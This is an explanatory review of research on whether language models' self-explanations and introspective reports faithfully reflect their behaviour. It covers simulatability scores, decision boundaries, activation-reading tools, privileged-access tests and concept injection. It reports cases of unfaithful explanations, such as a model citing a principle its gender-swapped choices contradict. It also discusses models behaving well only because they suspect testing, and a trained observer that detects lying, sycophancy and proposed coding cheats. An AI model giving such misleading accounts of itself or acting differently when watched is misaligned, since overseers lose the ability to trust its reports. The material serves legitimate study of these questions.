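| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

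All 18 models had positive scores. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, more capable models didn't reliably score higher. Extra reasoning also made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

Scores differed widely between subjects. The average NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where every Gemma model had a negative score. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% there, so its explanations made the predictions considerably worse.

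No explanation could have brought the scores to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who knew the most common answer to every question would score 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

The predictors here were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made a similar before-and-after comparison that included human users. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

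### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest models and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models listed in the paper. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these may be hard cases that they would have got wrong anyway.

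In one example, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The stated principle implies continuing in both versions, but the model chose the option that killed the men each time. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly to this question.

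The pedestrians' gender is the obvious explanation for the switch, but chance is also possible because each model answered each version only once. Repeated sampling would give a behaviour rate for each version and show which explanation is right.

In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing arbitrarily because the task required a choice. That might accurately describe a choice that could have gone either way, but it doesn't help a predictor. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG doesn't give credit for honest uncertainty.

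In the wider results, models seem to have trouble describing how they use some ordinary, relevant features. These results don't support the idea, which the gender example might suggest, that models mainly conceal influences they have been trained not to admit. On predictions of people's income, a change in race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely, but a change in education made one 1.6 times as likely. On breast cancer, a change in whether the patient had received radiation therapy made one 1.8 times as likely. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status but changed its income prediction when those details changed.

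### Asking a model which edit would change its answer

A model can also propose the altered input itself, as Llama 2 did when Madsen and colleagues asked it to edit a CV so that the model would answer yes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studies such proposals. In one example, a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. If asked what would have to be different for it to answer low risk, the model might say that his blood pressure would have to be 110.

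As with the CV, researchers can check this by giving the model the edited case in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, among others, found in 2025 that models' proposed edits usually change the answer.

A counterfactual explanation can be true but trivial. For example, "If he were 25 and in perfect health, I would have said low risk" is true of almost any model, so it reveals very little about this one. The smallest edit that changes the answer is more informative because it shows the point at which the model switches from one answer to another.

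To find that line, Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets, each containing every possible case. One combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to make 1,920 people, and seven models each predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other two covered house prices and heart disease. Because they had a model's answer to every case, they could look up the nearest case with a different answer and compare it with the one the model had proposed.

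When asked only for an edit that would change its answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But its edits were larger than necessary, by an average of 16% of the data's full range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To bring its own price prediction for a house above $1.5 million, o3 often gave the house the largest possible area and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

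When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models tended to change too little. On the income dataset, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all the datasets, the models found a smallest working edit only 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

Unstable answers can't explain much of this. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the edits that had failed did so under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain it either, since o3 could always pick the closest of four cases when asked.

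The models seem to have lacked self-simulation. In 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning compared possible edits carefully but never addressed whether the model's own answer would change. The model often wrote as if some other system would make the prediction. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

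The poor results here are compatible with the positive NSG scores. The NSG experiment sorted ages and measurements into broad bands, so a predictor could benefit just from learning that age mattered. Finding the smallest edit requires knowing the exact age at which the answer changes. A model might well be able to report which features it relies on without being able to report its thresholds for them.

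### Whether reading the activations helps

An explanation of a model's behaviour doesn't have to come from the model. Karvonen and colleagues applied the same before-and-after comparison to three tools that interpret activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* produces a free-form description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
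- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into many separate features, each with a short label.

The test used claims from CHIVE, the system that edits prompts to find what drives unexpected behaviour. A predictor read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. In one condition it had only the conversation, and in the others it could also query one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

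| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. They didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. More tool calls made no difference, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better prompts and settings.

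The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would change this recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about the difference between models that can and can't generate text. The predictor took this as a sign that the added requirement wouldn't change the recommendation, and was right.

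In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. But the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

One reason may be that the autoencoder's descriptions rarely stated a causal link. Karvonen and colleagues found such a link for only 3 of the 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour (the 0.6% mentioned earlier), so the predictor usually had to guess whether the feature had caused the behaviour. Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

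The same kinds of tool have helped uncover hidden behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the causes were features of the prompt itself, so they may not stand out in this way.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the common defence that these tools are better for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, a model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. On that evidence, thinking of the right explanation is often easier than recognising that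 it is right. However, four cases are few, and a tool that scans thousands of conversations for oddities could be useful even if models can guess its explanations from a description of the behaviour.

### What "I weigh price most" would score

Counterfactual simulatability rewards any information that improves predictions, even though it may not be about what caused the output. For example, the model that chose flat A over flat B could truthfully say "I weigh price most". This would help people predict its other choices, but the two flats cost the same and the model chose between them on distance.

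Suppose a researcher tests three explanations on ten altered versions of the choice. Some versions make one flat much cheaper, and the rest remove A's advantage in distance. An observer with no relevant information guesses and is right half the time. The table gives the expected NSG.

| Explanation | 8 changes in price, 2 in distance | 2 changes in price, 8 in distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I weigh price most" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
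| "I chose A because it was closer" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "A was closer and cost no more" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the left-hand column, the general statement lets the observer predict all eight price changes and guess the other two, for an expected accuracy of 0.9. With a baseline of 0.5, its NSG is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which is four times the score of the statement that names the deciding feature. The full causal report scores highest in both columns, so a complete answer does earn a better score. But a high score below that level could reflect knowledge of a general policy, knowledge of this decision, or a mixture of the two.

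One reply is that NSG is meant to measure this. Mayne and colleagues say that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's decision-making criteria, and a doctor who wants to predict the model's next diagnosis may need only those criteria. They also keep the altered cases close to the original, so a general statement has to hold for similar cases. This is a good defence of NSG as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't make a high NSG evidence of accurate causal self-report.

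CHIVE's claims are a stricter test of causal self-report because each concerns a single behaviour in a single prompt, usually a behaviour that a general account of the model wouldn't lead anyone to expect. Karvonen and colleagues found no gain when they gave predictors explanations from two Qwen models that weren't specially trained to explain themselves. They suggest that the contrast with the positive NSG results may come from the tasks, since the NSG experiment used simple classifications and theirs used odd behaviours and mistakes in open-ended conversations. This fits the idea that much of the NSG came from general criteria, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

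A more direct check would give predictors an explanation that the same model wrote for a different patient with the same diagnosis. If that helped nearly as much as the explanation for the patient in question, most of the gain would come from learning about the model's general policy.

### Which changes count, and who predicts them

As the flat example shows, the score also depends on which altered inputs the researcher chooses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users and developers should choose the kinds of input they care about.

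Some choices of altered question are clearly bad. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the observer needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't mention. Changing one detail at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through the menopause after 40. Using real cases that differ in one or two features avoids both problems, but limits the test to data that fits in a table. When Mayne and colleagues tried written questions about social stereotypes, two models that had scored about 35% in the main experiment scored 9% and 3%.

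The measured gain also depends on the strength of the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79% of the time without explanations, while Qwen3-32B was right 77% of the time with them. The NSG works out at about 23% with Gemini as the predictor and 34% with Qwen. An NSG is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular set of predictors. However, Mayne and colleagues show that the five predictors broadly agreed on which models gave the more useful explanations, and that nearly every combination of predictor and model showed some gain.

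Explanations may also help a weak predictor for a reason that has little to do with their content. In cases where the model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictor. But any confident argument for the original answer might make a predictor less likely to expect a change, and explanations that unrelated models wrote for the same answer produced most of the gain.

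### Causes that no prompt edit reaches

All these tests require someone to run the altered prompt, and anyone who can do that can see what the model does without needing its explanation. Explanations are most valuable where nobody can run the experiment, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested and never wrote that down.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a stand-in for such cases. They argue that some stand-in is unavoidable because a method can be scored only where the answer is known. If a tool fails there, they argue, it deserves less trust where nobody can check it. They add that many of their prompt edits work by changing how the model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence, so the test has some connection to what happens inside the model. Their argument gives more reason to distrust a tool that fails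 the test than to trust one that passes, since a tool could do well on causes that are visible in the prompt and still miss an unspoken suspicion.

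## Privileged access: whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

A model's explanation can help people predict its behaviour even if an outsider could have written it. A test for *privileged access* checks whether a model can use information about itself that an equally equipped outsider cannot. It is the language-model counterpart of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers.

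Li's strict definition of "equally equipped" gives the outsider the same resources as the model for training and for answering, plus access to the model's inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a model can report accurately on itself without having privileged access. If a user asks whether their suggestion changed a diagnosis, for example, the model could write a second diagnosis without the suggestion and compare the two, but an outsider who ran the model on the edited prompt would learn just as much.

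### The cross-model test

Researchers usually look for privileged access with a *cross-model test*. They collect facts about how model A behaves, train both A and another model B on those facts, and ask both to predict A's behaviour in new cases:

self-advantage = accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

If A does better, it may be using information that the training data doesn't contain.

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this design in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model what the second character of its output would be, and the correct answer would be "i". They asked for a property because, if they had asked for the whole output, the model could have ignored the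 question and just continued the sentence. They also didn't let the models write any reasoning before answering.

Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. In the cross-model test, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model and had trained on the same number and mix of examples. Binder and colleagues also checked that GPT-4o's lower accuracy wasn't due to too few training examples.

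They then took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on another model's responses. The new training data didn't describe the changed behaviour, but the model's predictions shifted to match it. If the model had only been repeating what it had learned about itself earlier, it would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

The ability was narrow. Models struggled to predict the third word of their own output, or anything that depended on a long output such as a story. The training didn't improve their performance on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

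### How alike the two models are

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that models as different as Llama and GPT-4o make a poor comparison. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its answers about behaviour may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to itself. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model as the outsider.

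Song and colleagues looked for such an advantage in 21 open models without training them to predict themselves. One of their experiments used pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

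They also asked the model in words which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

In an invented example, a model's answers correlate at 0.40 with its own probabilities, 0.39 with a near-twin's and 0.25 with an unrelated model's. Someone who compared it only with the unrelated model would report a self-advantage of 0.15. The advantage over the near-twin is only 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.15 comes from the unrelated model being less similar.

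The actual results followed this pattern. Song and colleagues analysed 294 sentence pairs after excluding those on which nearly all the models agreed. A model's answers were not a statistically significantly better match for its own probabilities than for those of the same model trained from a different random starting point, its chat-trained or untuned counterpart, or other models in its family. The models usually got the grammar questions right, so they had understood what the researchers were asking. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also found no advantage beyond what similarity between models would explain.

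Similarity also matters when models describe their own activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted each feature into explainer models as if it were a word, and trained the explainers to describe the kind of text that activates the feature. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the explainers had not been trained to describe.

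The table shows how similar each explainer's activations were to the target's and how good the explainer's descriptions were. For features, a judge model scored how closely each description matched a reference label. For whole activations, the score is 100 times the correlation between the activity a description predicts and the real activity.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity of activations | Features | Whole activations |
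| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The models tested have an advantage over unrelated models, but not over closely related ones. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Qwen, but only as well as its own earlier version. When Li and colleagues repeated the feature test with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat version of Gemma scored 57 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.

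The advantage seems to come largely from being able to read the target's activations. The 70B model needed a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. When this layer started from random values, the 70B model scored 63.9 on features and 12.6 on whole activations. When Li and colleagues started instead from a layer fitted to align the two models' activations, the scores rose to those in the table.

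However, using close relatives makes a tie harder to interpret. An exact copy of a model would tie with it in every test, even if the model could report its internal states perfectly. A self-advantage over a close relative would be strong evidence of privileged access, but a tie may only mean that the two models were too similar for the test to tell them apart.

### The cause of one answer

Li and colleagues' other two tasks are closer to causal self-report. In one, the explainer had to predict whether replacing some activations (activation patching) would change the answer, and to what. In the other, exam questions included an added hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

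Li and colleagues trained explainers in both directions, with 12,642 hint examples about each model. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

| Task | Model explained | By itself | By the other model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
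| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model could. This advantage can't come entirely from a model finding its own activations easier to read, because the hint task gives the explainer only text. In the patching task, Li and colleagues also trained explainers without showing them the inserted activation. When explaining themselves, Qwen still scored 59.9% and Llama 45.2%, and each kept at least half of its lead.

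Karvonen and colleagues ran a cross-model test with the same two models and found that neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did. They took each model in turn as the target and trained both models on 23,944 claims from CHIVE about it. Both then judged about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour.

Li and colleagues' hint test is a narrow case of the same task, since removing a hint is one kind of edit. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but they raise the possibility that self-advantages are fragile. They note that Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage in their own hint test with GPT-4o and Llama 70B, so using hints isn't enough to produce one.

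They also suggest that a broader task may need more data, because both models must learn how the target usually behaves before one of them can gain from privileged access. This learning would be quick for hints, which are very uniform. CHIVE's claims cover many kinds of behaviour, so both models might still be learning the target's usual behaviour even with almost twice as many examples.

Li and colleagues' results on features fit the opposite pattern, in which the advantage is largest at the start of training. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its own lower final scores. Li also expects privileged access to help most when data is scarce. Describing features is a different task from predicting the effects of edits, so these results don't refute Karvonen and colleagues' suggestion.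 Testing both models on CHIVE claims after increasing amounts of training would show whether a gap opens or closes.

The length of the answers may matter more. In the hint test, the target's answer is a single letter, and a model could work out internally which letter it would choose without the hint. CHIVE's claims concern a change in how often a behaviour appears across many free-form responses, which are often many sentences long. A model can't easily compute that change before answering yes or no. This explanation would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that models fail to predict properties of their long outputs.

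The scoring adds to this difference. A correct prediction in the hint test had to include the letter the model would choose, while CHIVE requires only a prediction of whether the behaviour would change. When Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change, using F1, which penalises both missed changes and false alarms, Llama's lead in explaining itself shrank to 74.2 against 71.3. Qwen's lead remained large, at 87.0 against 70.5, so scoring can't fully explain the difference. The length of the answers also doesn't obviously explain why Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints.

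### Outsiders with less information

Some evidence for privileged access comes from comparisons with an outsider that has learned nothing about the target model. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help predict its behaviour, and then replaced them with explanations from another model that had given the same answers to the same questions. The other model's explanations provided most of the improvement in prediction, but the model's own consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger.

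Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations reveal internal information that an external observer can't access. Their comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that a model's explanation contains information about that model in particular. Two models can both diagnose a patient with heart disease while relying on different features, and each will tend to cite the features it usually relies on. But an outsider who had seen a thousand of a model's diagnoses might also learn which features those are.

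Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, compared models without training any of them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predict which word will come at a given position, from first to tenth, in one's own response;
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma one would choose after reasoning about it;
- identify which of five similarly worded questions led to a given response;
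- write ten indirect clues to a secret word, for a fresh copy of the same model to guess.

On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.021) but appears to be small. The average score for self-introspection was 64.2%, and five of the ten individual models listed in the results had higher averages. The clue task did little to separate the models, since all of them scored above 90%.

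A self-advantage in this benchmark could easily come from similarity. A model that predicts behaviour by guessing what it would say itself will predict its own behaviour well, and better than it predicts other models'. An outsider that guesses the same way has no examples of the target's behaviour to correct its guess.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger gap, this time with outsiders trained on the same data. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The observer shares the assistant's weights, so when it looks back over a conversation it can draw on the assistant's activations as well as the text. Among other things, the researchers tested whether the observer could tell if the assistant had changed its ethical judgement to suit the user, lied under pressure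 or proposed cheating on a coding task.

| Source of the judgement | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Observer inside Qwen3.6-27B | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the transcript, without this training | 0.828 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The researchers take the observer's lead of more than 0.22 over the two trained outsiders as evidence of privileged access. But these outsiders did much worse than an outside model that had never seen the training data. Either the training suited them badly or they were poor at the task to begin with, so part of the observer's lead over them is probably due to their weakness. The observer led the untrained outsider by 0.079. When both could reason before answering, the observer only roughly matched GLM-5.3, an outside model reading the transcript.

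The pattern across tests is better evidence. The observer's lead over other methods was greatest on sycophancy and on *value leakage*, where unrelated information about values shifts a model's numerical estimates. Both depend on what the model would have answered if part of the prompt had been different, which the transcript doesn't show. On false claims to have run code or to be human, which an outsider can often recognise from the transcript, the observer did about as well as the best alternative.

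### From a self-advantage to inner access

The case for inner access works by elimination. Both models have learned from the same facts about A, so if A still predicts itself better than B does, it must be using something B lacks, namely A's own weights and the activations they produce. This inference is reasonable when the models are well matched, but it doesn't show how A uses its weights and activations.

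Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as a natural explanation of their results. A model asked whether its next number would be even could compute the number internally and then check. They count this as introspection. Self-simulation depends on the model's own weights, but the model is using the process that produces its behaviour, not necessarily observing it.

The questions couldn't have tested whether a model remembers an earlier computation, because the prompts were hypothetical and there was none to remember. The experiment that changed a model's behaviour also fits self-simulation well, because if a model predicts its behaviour by computing it, its predictions will automatically change when its behaviour does.

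A model that is stopped from writing out its reasoning can still simulate itself by computing an answer in its activations. To address this, Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer some of the ethical dilemmas after reasoning, answer them immediately, and predict without reasoning what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without fully simulating it.

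Another explanation is that the question made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text, which they conjecture leads to a broader analysis. If so, the model may have predicted its reasoned choice by making a better choice when asked for the prediction, without any knowledge of how it usually reasons.

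A model can sometimes determine through self-simulation alone whether the user's suggestion changed its diagnosis. But self-simulation would miss the model's reliance on another doctor's letter if the model would have made the same diagnosis from the symptoms without it, because removing the letter would not change the simulated diagnosis.

Under Li's strict definition, self-simulation would count for much less as evidence of privileged access, because the outsider may run the target model too. None of these experiments allowed this. If they had, the outsider could have predicted short answers almost perfectly by asking the target for them.

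A model may also learn facts about itself more easily than another model would, because the training data records what the first model said, in its own style. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, the questions also addressed both Llama and GPT-4o as "you". Llama could start from the answers it would already give, while GPT-4o had to learn to answer questions about "your" output as Llama would. The same number of examples might therefore teach Llama more, even if GPT-4o could eventually learn all the same facts.

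One test is to keep giving B more data. If B catches up, A had only a head start. Binder and colleagues' check on the number of examples is evidence against a head start explaining their result. In Li and colleagues' feature test, Qwen still trailed after training on all the data, although it also had to learn to read another model's activations. A head start can be useful when each training example requires an expensive experiment, but showing that A has one is a weaker finding than showing that A has information no outsider can obtain.

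### When the outsider does just as well

A tie may mean that the model has no useful information of its own, or that nobody has trained it to use that information. Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% of Li and colleagues' hint predictions right, and it rarely said that removing the hint would change its answer. A test at that stage would have found no sign of the ability it showed later. Song and colleagues' result therefore shows that the models didn't use privileged access to answer ordinary grammar questions, but it leaves open whether training could teach them to.

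Karvonen and colleagues trained their models, which makes their null result harder to dismiss. They also considered whether fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour and left their self-descriptions out of date. When they trained Qwen3-8B while keeping its ordinary behaviour almost constant, its predictions still did not improve.

Alternatively, all the predictors may have reached the same limit. The trained models, whether predicting themselves or each other, came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt. If the transcript already reveals nearly everything predictable about these claims, a model has little room to show that it knows more than an outsider. Their comparison between the self-trained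 Qwen and Opus could also have missed a small advantage, because its margin of error was about 0.02 in AUROC.

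## Grounding: whether the reported state produces the report

A model's reports may not come from the states they describe, even when the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Suppose a model says that it prefers quiet washing machines, and its choices show that it does. If the preference helped to produce the statement, the report is grounded. But the model may have learned the preference and the statement separately, and the wording would be the same.

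If a developer retrains the model to ignore noise, a grounded report should change with the preference, but a report that the model learned separately may stay the same and would then be false.

### How strict a definition to use

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their work on sampling temperature shows how little this requires. In one version of the experiment, they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The sentence causally links the temperature to the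 answer. The model sometimes answered incorrectly, but the aim was only to show that such reports are possible.

They chose an undemanding definition partly because some philosophers think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behaviour. On that view, a model that draws conclusions from its own sentence is doing something similar.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a causal link isn't enough. As Singh and colleagues summarise their proposal, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini fails this test, because anyone could read the sentence about stampeding hordes and guess that the temperature was high. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with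 unlimited resources could run a copy of the model and measure every activation.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, suggests that the plausibility of Comșa and Shanahan's definition depends on which causal processes count. A model that correctly infers from the transcript that a user's suggestion swayed it would satisfy the undemanding definition but not the stricter one. The user may not care about this difference, but it matters when an influence leaves no trace in the text, because then only a report that draws on something other than the text can reveal it.

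### Causal bypassing

Researchers often test introspection by changing a model and checking whether its self-report changes to match. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out a gap in this method. The change may affect the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes, which they call *causal bypassing*. For a model that learns to gamble, the two possibilities are:

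- **Grounded:** training produces a love of risk, and the love of risk produces the report "I take risks".
- **Bypassed:** training produces a love of risk, and also separately produces the report "I take risks".

Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether their models were introspecting or whether the training data had separately produced the behaviour and the report.

It can be hard to say whether the reported state produced the report, because the answer depends on what the report is about. If a single added pattern for risk drives both the model's choices and its report, the report is grounded in that pattern. But if something else made the model choose cautiously, it might still describe itself as risk-seeking.

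When Vaugrante and colleagues repaired models that had been trained on wrong trivia, the models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. The models' reports may therefore no longer have matched their behaviour, perhaps because the repair changed the self-descriptions more directly.

A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post replied that people do this too, often inferring their inner states from theory. Nisbett and Bellows's participants may have done so when they correctly said that an applicant's grades had made her seem intelligent.

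Lindsey's test of whether a model can detect a concept added to its activations is the only experiment Morris and Plunkett know of that effectively rules out bypassing. A pattern that represents bread can easily make the model say "bread", but it has no direct connection to the idea of an injected thought. If the pattern makes the model say that it detects an injected thought, something between the pattern and the report must have registered the change.

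### Lindsey's criteria

Lindsey sets out four conditions that a report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude 3.5 Haiku says it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model says it is a transformer because its training included that fact |
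| Internality | The state's influence on the report doesn't pass through text the model has written | Gemini works out its temperature from its own sentence |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it | A model says "I am thinking about love" only because someone has stimulated the concept |

An example helps explain the last condition. A model asked what it is thinking about will naturally begin "I am thinking about" and then choose a word. If someone has made "love" more likely, it will say "love". The sentence is true and depends on the internal state, but the model may have had no information about that state until it finished the sentence.

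Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. They provide indirect evidence because the model must say whether it detects an injected thought, and a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself answer that yes-or-no question.

### Concept injection

To find a pattern for a word, Lindsey gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for other words:

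*v* = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations in one layer of the model, multiplied by a strength *α*:

new activations = old activations + *αv*

Researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, report detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The order matters because a model that has just written an irrelevant word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

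The success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 depends on injecting the pattern at a good layer and strength. If the pattern is too weak, the model reports nothing, and if it is too strong, the model tends to talk about the concept without recognising it as an injected thought. Sometimes the concept affects the answer even though the model denies detecting an injected thought. For example, a model with the pattern for "ocean" said it detected none and added that the ocean remained calm.

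Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. To check whether the patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions that it normally answers no, and the patterns didn't increase its yes answers. The model might also have claimed a detection just to talk about the concept, so Lindsey told it to pick any concept to talk about if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

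The ability depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised something about the concept. People who ask a model why it gave an answer usually can't tell it what kind of influence to look for.

### The forced word

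Of these experiments, the closest to a causal self-report is the one in which Lindsey forced a random word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Lindsey was in effect asking whether the model or something else had produced that specific output. The model usually called the word an accident, but tended to accept it as intended if Lindsey had added the matching pattern to its earlier activations.

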